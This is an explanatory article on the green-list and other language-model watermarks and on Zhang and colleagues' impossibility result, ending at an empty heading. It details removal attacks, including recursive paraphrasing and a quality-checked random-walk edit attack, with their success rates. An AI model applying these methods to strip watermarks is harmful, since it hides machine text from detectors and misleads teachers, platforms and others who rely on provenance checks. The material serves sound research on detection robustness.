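# Hanlin Zhang's impossibility result for AI watermarks and the debate over it

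## How text watermarks work, and the 2023 dispute over paraphrasing

A text watermark is a statistical signal that a developer plants in a language model's output during generation so that a detector can later recognise the output. Readers do not notice the signal, but the detector can find it with a secret key, a random value that decides where the signal lies. Watermarks are in demand because fluent machine text costs almost nothing to produce, and people use it for spam, fake reviews and coursework. Developers also want to keep machine text out of the training data for later models.

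In November 2023 Hanlin Zhang, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, and five coauthors proved that, under two assumptions about the attacker, someone willing to accept a different answer of equal quality can remove any watermark. The proof followed months of argument over the narrower question of whether a watermark survives paraphrasing.

### How the green-list watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 or more. At each step the model gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Most sentences can continue in several good ways, so the program can bias the draw without spoiling the sentence.

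*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) used that room for the green-list watermark, the scheme at the centre of the dispute. Before each draw, a secret function of the previous token seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The program then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. With δ = 2, the odds of drawing a green token rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If every token were equally likely and a quarter of them were green, the chance of drawing a green one would rise from 25% to 71%.

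The tilt has little effect when one word is far more likely than the others. For example, if a model gives "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack", and "Obama" is red, its probability is still at least 93% after the tilt. This protects the quality of the text, but it also makes the signal weak in computer code and memorised passages.

Detection does not require the model. Anyone with the key can rebuild the green list at each position and count the hits. Text written without knowledge of the lists should land on green about γ of the time, and the detector measures the surplus with a z-score:

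z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text in tokens. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what is expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count under chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4. In theory, the probability of flagging a text that the watermarked model did not write (the false positive rate) is then about 3 in 100,000. At that threshold, with half the vocabulary green, the detector caught 98.4% of unaltered 200-token outputs.

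Suppose γ is 0.25 and someone rewrites a watermarked text until only 33% of its tokens are green. At 200 tokens, the detector finds 66 green tokens against an expected 50. The standard deviation is 6.1, so z is about 2.6 and the text passes as unmarked. At 800 tokens, it finds 264 against an expected 200. The standard deviation is 12.2, so z is about 5.2 and the detector flags the text. The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the text's length, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. A long enough text can therefore still be detected after rewriting, provided its green share stays above γ. The text in this example would cross the threshold at about 470 tokens.

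### The case against detection

The first green-list paper already included an estimate of how much tampering the watermark could survive. It considered a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, with half the vocabulary green at each step. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in the worst possible places can make 400 tokens red, because each token also determines the list for the next one. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z-score of 6.3. By this calculation, an attacker would have to change about a quarter of the tokens or more to remove the watermark.

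A good paraphrase changes more than a quarter of a text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model called DIPPER to rewrite whole paragraphs, with controls for how many words to change and how much to reorder the content. At the strongest setting, one pass over watermarked texts of 300 tokens cut detection from about 100% to between 51% and 57%, depending on the model and the task, at a false positive rate of 1%. By an automatic measure of similarity, more than nine in ten of those rewrites kept the meaning.

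In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) drew a harsher conclusion from the same kind of attack. Their paper first came out in March 2023 and has changed since. A survey that October by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, describes the paper's watermark test as using a light paraphraser called PEGASUS. The stronger, recursive experiment appears to come from a later revision.

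For that experiment, the team took 1,000 news articles and gave the first 300 or so tokens of each to a watermarked model, which wrote about 300 more. The next 300 tokens of the real article served as the human comparison. A paraphraser rewrote the machine text, then rewrote its own output, for five rounds in total. Before the attack, the detector caught 99.8% of the texts from a 13-billion-parameter model at a false positive rate of 1%. One round with DIPPER lowered this to 80.7%, and one round with Llama 2, a general chat model, lowered it to 54.6%. Two rounds brought detection below 50% in every setting, and five rounds brought it below 20%, with a rate of 9.7% in the paper's headline case.

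The quality of the rewritten text is harder to judge. Crowd workers rated each paraphraser's rewrites of 20 passages. For keeping the content, 70% of DIPPER's rewrites and 83% of Llama 2's got a 4 or 5 out of 5. For grammar, the figures were 89% and 88%. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 5.2 to 8.7 with DIPPER and to 10.5 with Llama 2 after five rounds. Scores on a question-answering test fell only from 97% to 95.5% at worst, but the test was easy because the prompt included the correct answer and the only question was whether the passage agreed with it.

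Sadasivan and colleagues call the loss of quality slight. That seems fair for the average rewrite, but it is generous for the fifth round, where raters judged that 17.5% of DIPPER's versions had kept the topic but lost most of the information. One of the paper's examples starts as a report on Ireland's under-19 women's football team, which had beaten Bulgaria and Greece. In Llama 2's third rewrite, the team is Northern Ireland's and has beaten Spain and Scotland.

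### What the AUROC bound says about watermarks

The same paper contains a theorem, and much of the argument in 2023 was about its reach. It relates two quantities. The total variation distance, TV, compares the texts that a model produces with the texts that people produce. It is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. Identical sources have a TV of 0, and sources that never overlap have a TV of 1. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, grades a detector across all its possible thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The theorem holds for every detector:

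AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The bound follows because a detector flags a set of texts at each threshold, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If the false positive rate is x, the detector's curve cannot rise above the smaller of x + TV and 1, and the area under that line is the bound. For TV = 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, the same detector could catch at most 21% of machine texts.

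This matters for detectors that have no watermark to look for. They rely on whatever differences remain between machine and human prose, and Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better models will leave fewer of them. Their evidence is thin. They estimated the total variation distance for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that it fell as the model grew. But to make the calculation feasible, they first grouped the whole vocabulary into five bins. Merging tokens can only hide differences, so the estimates are lower bounds, and a falling lower bound does not show that the true distance fell.

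A watermark is designed to make the distribution of AI text differ from that of human text. The TV between watermarked and human text can be close to 1, in which case the bound permits a nearly perfect detector. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge this, so they apply the inequality to rewrites of a watermarked passage instead. They compare the versions a paraphraser would write with the versions people would write. The rate at which a detector flags the paraphraser's versions can exceed the rate for the human versions by at most the TV between the two groups. So if a paraphraser rewrites exactly as people do, a detector that flags its versions must flag the human ones just as often.

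The inequality is correct, but its conclusion depends on such a paraphraser existing, which the inequality does not show. The human versions in the comparison are also rewrites of a marked passage rather than ordinary human writing. They may still carry some of the mark, so a detector can flag them without flagging text that people wrote from scratch.

Krishna and colleagues rejected the theorem on other grounds. They proposed that a provider store everything its model writes and search the store for close matches. The accuracy of this method does not depend on how human the text sounds. With 15 million stored outputs, it caught 80% to 97% of paraphrases at a false positive rate of 1%. In later work, five rounds of recursive paraphrasing reduced detection by this kind of method to below 60% as well.

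### The replies: more text, more evidence

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted the bound but questioned its setting, in which a detector sees only one text. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, as long as the sources differ at all. With a TV of 0.1 for a single text, the best possible AUROC is about 0.6. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², so halving the single-text TV quadruples the number needed. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% on single texts to 97% on pairs. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, though longer texts still helped. Neither detector relied on a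 watermark.

Sadasivan and colleagues replied that the sentences in a document are not independent, and that a teacher cannot ask a student for many essays just to check whether AI wrote them. Chakraborty and colleagues do have a version of their result for dependent text, but it requires more text. Their best possible detector also requires knowing the distributions of both human and AI text, and nobody knows the distribution of human writing. A watermark avoids this problem because the key determines exactly what the detector should count.

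Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), who developed the green-list scheme, made that point in June 2023 and ran the fullest set of tests. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, they argue that detectors that don't use a watermark fail because they lack a usable description of how machine and human text differ, not because the two are alike. (Later "undetectable" watermarks hide the difference from everyone who lacks the key.) They also proposed grading a detector by how much text it needs. After a single rewrite by DIPPER or by GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, the AUROC of their watermark fell by 0.05 to 0.15 at about 200 tokens, but it was above 0.9 again by 600 tokens.

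Mixing marked passages into human-written text reduced detection accuracy more. When marked passages made up a quarter of the document, the AUROC was below 0.85 at 600 tokens according to the results section, but the introduction reports more than 0.95 for what looks like the same case. When only a tenth of the document was marked, a detector that searches for the most suspicious stretch did much better than one that scores the whole document.

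Human paraphrases were the hardest to detect. Fourteen graduate students rewrote watermarked answers to remove the watermark while keeping the length and content, and the best of them could win $100 gift certificates. The detector still found the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Two writers left so much of the watermark intact that the detector needed only about 250 tokens. It failed to detect the watermark for one writer, listed as writer 13, who paraphrased well and also submitted too little text for the evidence to build up.

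The 800-token figure counts all the passages a writer submitted, combined. The original answers were only 200 to 300 words long, so a single rewritten answer could well have escaped detection. The watermark was also stronger than in the machine tests (δ = 4 instead of 2), and the team chose passages that had a z-score above 9 before rewriting. In a side test at δ = 4, people preferred the unmarked answer in 62% of 177 comparisons.

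The two Maryland teams' results contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest. One team measured detection at a false positive rate of 1% on 300 tokens after as many as five rewrites. The other tested longer texts after one rewrite and mostly reported AUROC, which can be high even when detection at a strict threshold is poor. A watermark can fail on a short essay that someone has reworked several times and still expose a network of accounts that posts all day. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that a motivated attacker can break a watermark, but they claim that avoiding detection now takes effort, which it did not before.

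All these numbers come from models that are now outdated, but paraphrasing is still a standard test and still weakens detection. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), one rewrite by a 7-billion-parameter model cut detection of a new watermark to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another. *PASA* (2026) and *OpenStamp* (2026) report that watermarks survive better when they follow a passage's meaning more than its exact words. But paraphrasing can also lower the quality of the text. Preliminary tests in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) often produced low-quality paraphrases, especially of translations.

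In mid-2023 both sides still required the attacker to change the words but keep the meaning. The crowd workers scored rewrites for preserved content, and the graduate students had instructions to preserve it. The case for robustness depends on this requirement, because a faithful rewrite has to reuse names, long words and stock phrases, which preserve fragments of the original token sequence that still carry the signal. But a student who needs an essay, or a spammer who needs a product review, doesn't have to keep the first draft's meaning. Another answer to the same prompt would do as well, and it can be a very different text. On a scale from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical texts, the paraphrases in *WoE Wrote It?* scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to one prompt scored 0.13 against each other.

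## What Zhang and coauthors proved in November 2023

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) dropped the requirement that an attacker keep the meaning of the text. The attacker may instead submit any answer that is as good as the original. Of the six authors, Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and Boaz Barak were at Harvard, Danilo Francati and Giuseppe Ateniese were at George Mason University, and Daniele Venturi was at Sapienza University of Rome. The version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) replaces "Generative Models" in the subtitle with the narrower "Language Models".

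The paper calls a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. At a minimum, its detector must recognise text copied and pasted unchanged. The first green-list paper estimated that an attacker must change about a quarter of the tokens. This is a weak guarantee because it does not cover an attacker who changes more.

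The theorem rules out watermarks with a public detector, which anyone can run, and watermarks whose detector requires a secret key. Secret-key watermarks are easier to build because the attacker cannot check a text against the detector. The theorem holds even if the detector sees the prompt and the developer uses the model's internal workings to plant the signal. The attacker can only send prompts to the watermarked model and read the answers, and has no other model of comparable ability.

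### An equally good answer is enough

In the December 2023 talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Barak (2023) gave the example of a student who only wants an A. The paper turns the grade into a quality function Q(x, y), which scores an answer y to a prompt x between 0 and 1. The attacker receives a watermarked answer y and produces a new text y′. The attack succeeds if the detector does not flag y′ and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y). Without the second condition, the attacker could succeed with any text the detector does not flag. The best success rate the attacker can expect is 1 − ε_pos, where ε_pos is the false positive rate, because the detector sometimes flags even text unrelated to the watermark.

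The theorem would not hold in general if the attacker had to preserve the text's meaning. When a prompt asks for a story, for example, the model can choose the characters' names and appearance, and those choices could carry a watermark. An attacker who had to keep them might be unable to remove it. If the prompt dictates the names, the attacker can't change them, but the model can't use them to carry a signal either. Zhang and colleagues also argue that, in practice, attackers care about how well the text fits the prompt. Someone who wants a fake newspaper story about an event needs it to report the event convincingly, but the details can vary.

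### The two oracles

The attacker in this proof has two oracles. In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a black box that performs a task on request, and a proof can use one without explaining how it works. The quality oracle returns Q(x, y) for any prompt x and answer y. The perturbation oracle, P, takes a prompt and a text and returns a randomly altered version of the text, for example with new words in one short passage.

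The perturbation oracle can fail most of the time. For every prompt x and every text y, it only has to satisfy

Pr[Q(x, P(x, y)) ≥ Q(x, y)] ≥ ε_pert

for some fixed ε_pert above zero. If ε_pert is 0.1, nine in ten of its changes may make the text worse.

The theorem also needs a mixing condition so that the changes can lead far enough away from the original. The texts of at least quality q can be pictured as points on a map, with an arrow from one point to another if the perturbation oracle can turn the first text into the second in one change. The map must be irreducible, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every point to every other. This ensures that no group of good answers is cut off from the rest by worse ones.

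The map must also be aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of the round trips along the arrows from a point back to itself have no common divisor greater than 1. If every change moved the text back and forth between two groups, the number of steps would always determine which group it was in.

A random walk on a finite map with both properties gradually forgets its starting point. The probabilities of being at each text approach a single stationary distribution, π, which one more step leaves unchanged. The mixing time is the smallest number of steps after which the walk is within a chosen distance ε_dist of π from every possible start. Zhang and colleagues use a standard bound on it:

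t ≤ O( 1/(1 − g) × log( 1/(π_min × ε_dist) ) )

Here π_min is the probability of the least likely text under π, and g is the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the table of probabilities for moving between texts. When g is close to 1, the map has bottlenecks and the walk can stay in one region for a very long time. The paper does not estimate g for any real language model, so the theorem guarantees that the walk mixes but not that it does so quickly.

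Some prompts have too few good answers for a random walk to move between them. In slides for a talk, Zhang and colleagues contrast a request for research suggestions, which has many good answers, with the question of who the US president is.

### The proof, step by step

The attacker starts with the watermarked answer and gets its score, q₀, from the quality oracle. The perturbation oracle then makes a random change. If the new text scores at least q₀, the attacker keeps it and continues from there. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another change to the previous text. Each new score is compared with q₀, so small losses of quality cannot add up.

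The texts that the attacker keeps form a random walk on the map of answers with quality q₀ or better. After the mixing time, the current text is nearly a random draw from π, which depends on the prompt, the perturbation oracle and the quality floor q₀. The developer drew the secret key independently of the prompt and the oracle, and the proof treats the floor as independent of the key too. The final text is therefore as unrelated to the key as one written by someone who never saw the watermarked answer.

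The last step uses the definition of the false positive rate. A detector with a randomly chosen key flags any fixed text with probability at most ε_pos. The same limit applies to a text drawn at random, independently of the key. So the detector misses the final text with probability at least (1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist), and a long enough walk brings the second factor as close to 1 as the attacker likes.

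Suppose, for example, that an answer has 200 places where either of two words would be equally good, one green and the other red. The watermarked version has 150 green words. Chance would give an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the surplus is 50 and z is about 7.1. Each perturbation step picks a place at random and chooses one of its two words by coin toss. (The coin can land on the word already there, which keeps the walk aperiodic.) The step requires neither the key nor knowledge of the colours, and it doesn't make the answer worse because the two words are equally good. On average, each step removes 1/200 of the remaining surplus. After 200 steps the surplus is about 18 and z is about 2.6. After 400 steps the surplus is about 7 and z is about 1.

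### How often the attack succeeds

Theorem 2, the paper's main formal result, states that the attack succeeds with a probability of about

(1 − ε_pos)/2

and makes at most O(t_max/ε_pert) requests to the perturbation oracle. Here t_max is the longest mixing time for any of the models and prompts that the theorem covers, and the O means "up to a constant factor". Dividing by ε_pert accounts for the discarded changes. If one change in ten preserves quality, a walk of 1,000 steps takes about 10,000 tries.

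The factor of 1/2 comes from how much mixing the theorem assumes. Each model and prompt has a median quality for its watermarked answers, and q_min is the lowest of these medians. Theorem 2 assumes that the walk mixes for every quality floor from q_min upwards. A watermarked answer has at least an even chance of scoring q_min or higher. If it scores lower, the theorem gives no guarantee, although the attack may still work.

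A longer version, Theorem 6, replaces the median with any percentile v. The probability of success becomes

ε = (1 − v/100) × (1 − ε_pos) × (1 − ε_dist) × (1 − p_fail)

where p_fail is the probability that the perturbation oracle produces too few acceptable changes in the allotted number of tries. With v = 50 and the last two factors close to 1, this is Theorem 2. With v = 10, the first factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In exchange, the walk must also mix for lower quality floors. The paper's introduction describes an attacker who succeeds with probability close to one, and that claim needs the longer version with a small v.

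Corollary 1 applies Theorem 2 to specific numbers. If the false positive rate is 1/10 and half of all changes preserve quality, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − 1/10)/2 = 9/20, or 45%, and the number of tries is proportional to t_max. The ceiling is 90%. That false positive rate is too high for a university to use, because the detector would accuse one innocent student in ten. Lowering the rate protects honest writers but also strengthens the theorem's guarantee to the attacker. At the green-list detector's theoretical rate of 3 in 100,000, the guarantee rises to just under 50%, and the ceiling to almost 100%.

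### How this differs from the AUROC bound

The new theorem does not involve human text, so a watermark cannot escape it by making machine text differ from human text, as it can with the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues. The attack works because the detector must flag almost none of the texts written without the key, and the walk ends at such a text.

The AUROC bound also doesn't show how to remove a signal. Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure that turns a marked text into an unmarked one, and they show that it works whenever the attacker has the two oracles. Sato and colleagues made an earlier impossibility claim for watermarks in October 2023, but their attacker had unlimited computing time and access to the original model without the watermark, and so had little need to remove one.

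### Experiments on text and images

To test the attack, the team gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 the first 20 tokens of news articles and had it write 200-token completions with each of three watermarks. The first was the green-list watermark. The second, Unigram, is a variant with a single fixed green list, designed to withstand a limited number of edits. The third, EXP, leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average over all possible keys.

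A smaller open model, T5, served as the perturbation oracle and proposed new wording for short passages. The quality oracle combined GPT-3.5 with a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Afterwards GPT-4, which had no part in the attack, compared each result with the watermarked original. Each pair was presented in both orders because GPT-4 tends to favour whichever text comes first. A strong preference for the new text scored +1, a strong preference for the original −1, and anything else 0.

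| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4 quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

The averages after the attack are well below the paper's thresholds for the green-list detector (4) and Unigram (6). They are even below 1.645, a threshold at which a detector would wrongly flag about 5% of unmarked texts.

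These z-scores show that the attack can bring a text below a threshold, but they do not show that the walk mixed. If the texts had become independent of the key, their average z-score would be about 0. The team usually scored the intermediate texts and stopped when one fell below 1.645, which would explain why the green-list average is just under that number. The attacker in the theorem has no key and cannot see these scores. For attackers who know nothing about the detector, the paper describes a rule that stops the walk once a set share of the words has changed.

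The quality scores look good but have limitations. A score of −0.088 means that GPT-4's strong preferences for the original outnumbered its strong preferences for the new text by about 9 in every 100 comparisons. Slight preferences counted as zero, so a small but consistent loss of quality would not show up. The averages cover hundreds of examples, but only ones where the attack succeeded, and the team had removed repetitive watermarked texts beforehand. A separate graph, based on only 12 prompts, shows quality staying near zero during the walk while the z-score falls.

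One of the paper's examples is a story about Hakeem Butler, an American football player on his way to a tryout for professional scouts. In the watermarked version, he travels to Indianapolis by bus from the middle of Iowa. After ten steps of the attack, he drives there from Iowa City "straight down the I-35 corridor". The z-score has dropped from 7.34 to 4.59, and the quality score is still 0. Interstate 35 does not go to Indianapolis, so the quality score does not guarantee accuracy, though a teacher marking an essay might miss the error too.

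In a control experiment, T5 wrote 40 completions by itself. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time, whichever text came first. Since T5 did not write as well by itself, the quality of the final texts must have come from the original answers and from the rejection of bad changes.

The team also tested the green-list watermark on longer texts, of 400 to 800 tokens. The z-score of the unaltered texts kept rising with length, as the formula predicts, but the z-score after the attack levelled off. This weakens the main defence from mid-2023, that paraphrased text can still be detected if it is long enough, because the walk can keep replacing words until little of the surplus of green-list words remains.

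For images, the team used a model that repainted small random squares. One target was Stable Signature, a watermark built into the part of an image generator that produces the final picture. Its average p-value, the probability of seeing such a strong signal by chance, rose from about 6 in a million to 0.059. For Invisible Watermark, which the Stable Diffusion image generators use by default, it rose from about 18 in a million to 0.206. GPT-4's quality scores were −0.088 for Stable Signature and −0.138 for Invisible Watermark. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the models that made the images. An attacker with such a model could nearly generate an unmarked picture from scratch. The T5 control had ruled out this possibility for text.

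### What Zhang and colleagues concluded

The attack's advantage is that it does not depend on how a watermark works, but the team does not present it as the best way to defeat any particular watermark. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a blog post about the paper, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) call the attack a "proof of concept" that "does not work perfectly or very efficiently".

Zhang and coauthors expect better models to help attackers more than developers, and they explain why with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has N good answers. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns any text into a number that looks random. The attacker adds to the prompt the condition that the hash of the answer must fall in the lowest 1/N of the possible range. On average, one good answer will qualify. If the model can find that answer, it has no other good answer to choose from, and a watermark requires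 a choice between answers. Models in November 2023 could not evaluate even simple hash functions, and the real attack does not use one.

Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks. Such watermarks can help keep AI output out of later training data, where nobody is trying to hide it, and trace an exact text or image to its source. They also make cheating and misinformation somewhat harder, which may be enough against people who make little effort.

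The policy advice follows from the same distinction. The 2024 version of the paper opens with the definition of watermarking in a US executive order of October 2023, which describes the embedded information as "typically difficult to remove". Edelman and colleagues want future regulation to rest on a realistic view of what watermarks can do, and they think watermarks will probably not stop a determined attacker. They argue that verifying where content came from is often more important against disinformation than finding out whether AI made it, and that cryptography can help establish the source.

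## Whether the attacker's two oracles exist in practice

The theorem applies only to attackers who have both a quality oracle and a perturbation oracle. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025), a theory paper, therefore treats the result as showing that robust watermarks are vulnerable "in principle". How vulnerable they are in practice depends on whether anyone has both oracles.

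### The authors' defence

Zhang and colleagues defend the quality oracle with the rule of thumb that checking an answer is easier than writing one, or at least no harder. A model that can write a good essay should also recognise one, so the attacker can ask the watermarked model to grade each new version. The watermark doesn't interfere, because the attacker uses only the model's grades and none of its text. The proof assumes perfect grades, but for imperfect ones the team offers a looser definition of success, in which the new text may score slightly lower than the original.

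Zhang and his coauthors call the perturbation oracle the "more subtle" assumption and concede that it fails for some prompts. If a prompt asks for the solution to a set of linear equations in a fixed format, only one answer is right, and any change makes it wrong. But the answer to such a prompt can't be watermarked either, because a watermark requires many good answers, from which the key can select a small share. They conclude that wherever a watermark is feasible, a perturbation oracle should be too.

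That conclusion does not quite follow. A watermark needs many good answers, but the random walk also needs them to lie close together. A model composes each answer from scratch, so it can produce either of two essays with no sentence in common, whereas the attacker has to get from one to the other in small steps. The difference matters little for the green-list watermark, which hides its signal in small word choices, but the theorem is about every possible watermark.

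### The hash-function argument and its reversal

The team's argument that better models favour the attacker relies on a hash condition met, on average, by one of a prompt's N good answers. The attacker doesn't know N but could find it by binary search. Even with the right N, there is about a 37% chance that no good answer meets the condition and a 26% chance that two or more do. The attacker would therefore mix a random string into the hash and try again with a new string when necessary.

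A model that can run code can now compute the hash of a text easily, but finding a text with a given hash is much harder. If the hash behaves like a random function, the model has to try about N good answers to find one that qualifies. An answer with 200 places where either of two words would do has 2²⁰⁰ versions, or about 10⁶⁰. The argument therefore needs a hash simple enough for the model to steer its answer towards the right value, and better models alone do not guarantee that.

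An online commenter used the thought experiment as a counterexample to the attack. Once the model has found an answer that meets the condition, almost any change to the text gives it a different hash and breaks the condition, so the walk cannot move. An attacker who doesn't know the other good answers can't jump to one either. The commenter concluded that only claims about average results on realistic tasks could be true.

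This objection fails if the prompt has a single good answer. The attacker can't change the text but doesn't need to, because the detector must have a low false positive rate. The answer is the same whatever the key, so the detector flags it with probability at most ε_pos.

The objection holds when there are many good answers and they lie far apart. Suppose a prompt has 10³⁰ good answers, and adding a hash condition leaves one in 10²⁰ of them, or ten billion. With a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the detector flags about 300,000 of the ten billion on average, and a sufficiently capable model could always pick one of those. Nearly all of the ten billion are unmarked, but the attacker will never reach them because a random edit would meet the hash condition only about once in 10²⁰ tries.

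A low false positive rate thus guarantees that unmarked good answers exist, but not that a path leads to one. Zhang and colleagues' proof gets the path by separately assuming that the good answers are connected. Prompts like this one violate the theorem's assumptions, so they don't disprove it. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary prompts satisfy those assumptions.

### Does the walk forget where it started?

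*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The UCLA team had Llama 3.1 70B respond to prompts for school essays, journalism and fiction, producing 270 texts marked with one of three watermarks. The first was a version of the green-list watermark that bases each list on several previous tokens. The second, SIR, bases the list on the meaning of the preceding text, so paraphrasing should disturb it less. The third, Adaptive, also uses the text's meaning, and marks only the places where the model has many plausible next words.

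They attacked these texts with seven editing methods. Two replaced single words, one refilled six-token gaps as in the 2023 attack, one paraphrased a sentence at a time, and three paraphrased the whole document. The walks ran for 100 to 1,000 steps, depending on the size of the edits.

Nobody can calculate the mixing time for real text, because there are far too many possible texts. The team instead took two answers to the same prompt, edited one, and asked a language model which of the two the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only guess and would be right half the time. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly in 98.84% of 4,555 tests. GPT-4o correctly answered all but four of the remaining 53, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, correctly answered those four.

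So the walks did not mix within these limits. This is not very surprising, because a thousand random single-word replacements in a 500-word article would leave about 68 of the original words untouched, even if the attacker kept every replacement. The subject and the order of the argument can survive many more replacements. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that a far longer walk might still mix, but some edits were slow. One of the whole-document paraphrasers took 213 seconds per step, or nearly six hours for 100 steps on a single text.

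But a text can lose its watermark even if its wording can still be traced to its source. The attacker needs a text that is independent of the key, and that text can keep any other features of the original. In the study, sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing never hid a text's origin from all three models, yet it cut the average z-score of SIR from 5.32 to 0.52, close to the score expected for unmarked text.

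The tracing result counts against the theorem's generality. Full mixing would erase every signal, including one hidden by the developer in the plot or the characters' names. A walk that stops early erases only some features, and a developer can try to put the watermark in the features that survive. The developer could also use those features to match a text against the store of past outputs that Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023, but would have to find the source among millions of texts instead of two.

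### How well models judge quality

To test the quality oracle, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons between watermarked answers and versions of them after one, ten or twenty edits. They counted quality as preserved if the person preferred the edited text or called it a tie. They then checked how well various models predicted these judgments.

They began with the judge that Zhang and colleagues had suggested, the watermarked model itself. Its verdicts were inconsistent and favored texts in a particular position, so they swapped the order of the texts, explained the task in more detail and tried showing it a list of the edits. With a prompt that explained the task, Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 score of 66.9%. F1 combines the share of approved texts that deserved approval with the share of deserving texts that were approved. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on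 some of the human verdicts, reached 77.4%.

F1 is not quite the right measure for this attack, because approving a bad edit leaves damage in the text, while rejecting a good one only loses the attacker a little time. People agreed with 84.6% of the prompted Llama's approvals, compared with 74.5% of the trained GPT-4o's. A cautious judge could therefore be more useful than the F1 ranking suggests, provided it doesn't reject so many edits that the walk gets stuck.

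The attacks used neither model. GPT-4o was too expensive to run at every step, so the team chose InternLM, a reward model with 20 billion parameters. People disagreed with about a third of its approvals, and a long random walk gives it many chances to accept a bad edit. After 150 sentence edits checked by InternLM, people judged only 47.8% of the texts to be as good as the originals.

Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that language models are worse at checking than at writing because they learn from finished text and rarely see drafts with criticism attached. The judges behind the 77.4% figure were models from 2024 and early 2025, and later models may exceed it. The team lists cheaper reasoning models among the things that could make the attack viable.

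### How often the watermark came off

The team counted a watermark as removed if the final score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. By that test, the attacks succeeded 26.1% of the time on average. Ten volunteers then compared successful texts with their originals, up to 20 for each combination of watermark and editing method. The success rate was 10.5% counting only texts they judged at least as good as the original.

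| Watermark | Average removal rate | Average after human review | Best editing method after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 24.3% | 10.2% | 22.7% (six-token gaps) |
| SIR | 43.8% | 16.7% | 48.6% (sentences) |
| Adaptive | 10.3% | 4.5% | 18.1% (whole document) |

These results are much worse for the attacker than those from 2023, when Zhang and colleagues averaged scores only over successful attacks. The texts were also longer, and the walks ran for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping once the watermark score was low enough. If the attacker could see the detector's score, as anyone could with a public detector, and stop at the lowest point, the average removal rate before human review rose to 36.4%. For sentence edits, it was 87.7% against SIR and 89.5% against the green-list watermark.

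The 10.5% average understates the threat in other ways. It gives equal weight to all seven editing methods, including single-word replacements that never removed the Adaptive watermark, but an attacker would use the method that works best. The threshold also allows the detector to flag about 2% of innocent texts. A university would want a much lower false-positive rate, which would let more attacked texts pass.

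The attacker's best result, 48.6%, is a removal rate of 74.7% multiplied by the share of texts that human reviewers judged to have kept their quality, 13 out of 20. With so small a sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 60%. The reviewers were volunteers, mostly with a background in science or engineering and no special training in judging prose. A student using the attack could read the result and start again if it was poor, but without a public detector they would not know whether the watermark was gone.

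Even so, the study is good evidence against the claim that anyone with a small model and some patience can strip any watermark without lowering the text's quality. The Adaptive watermark in particular was hard to remove. The study is weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with better judges.

### Islands of good answers

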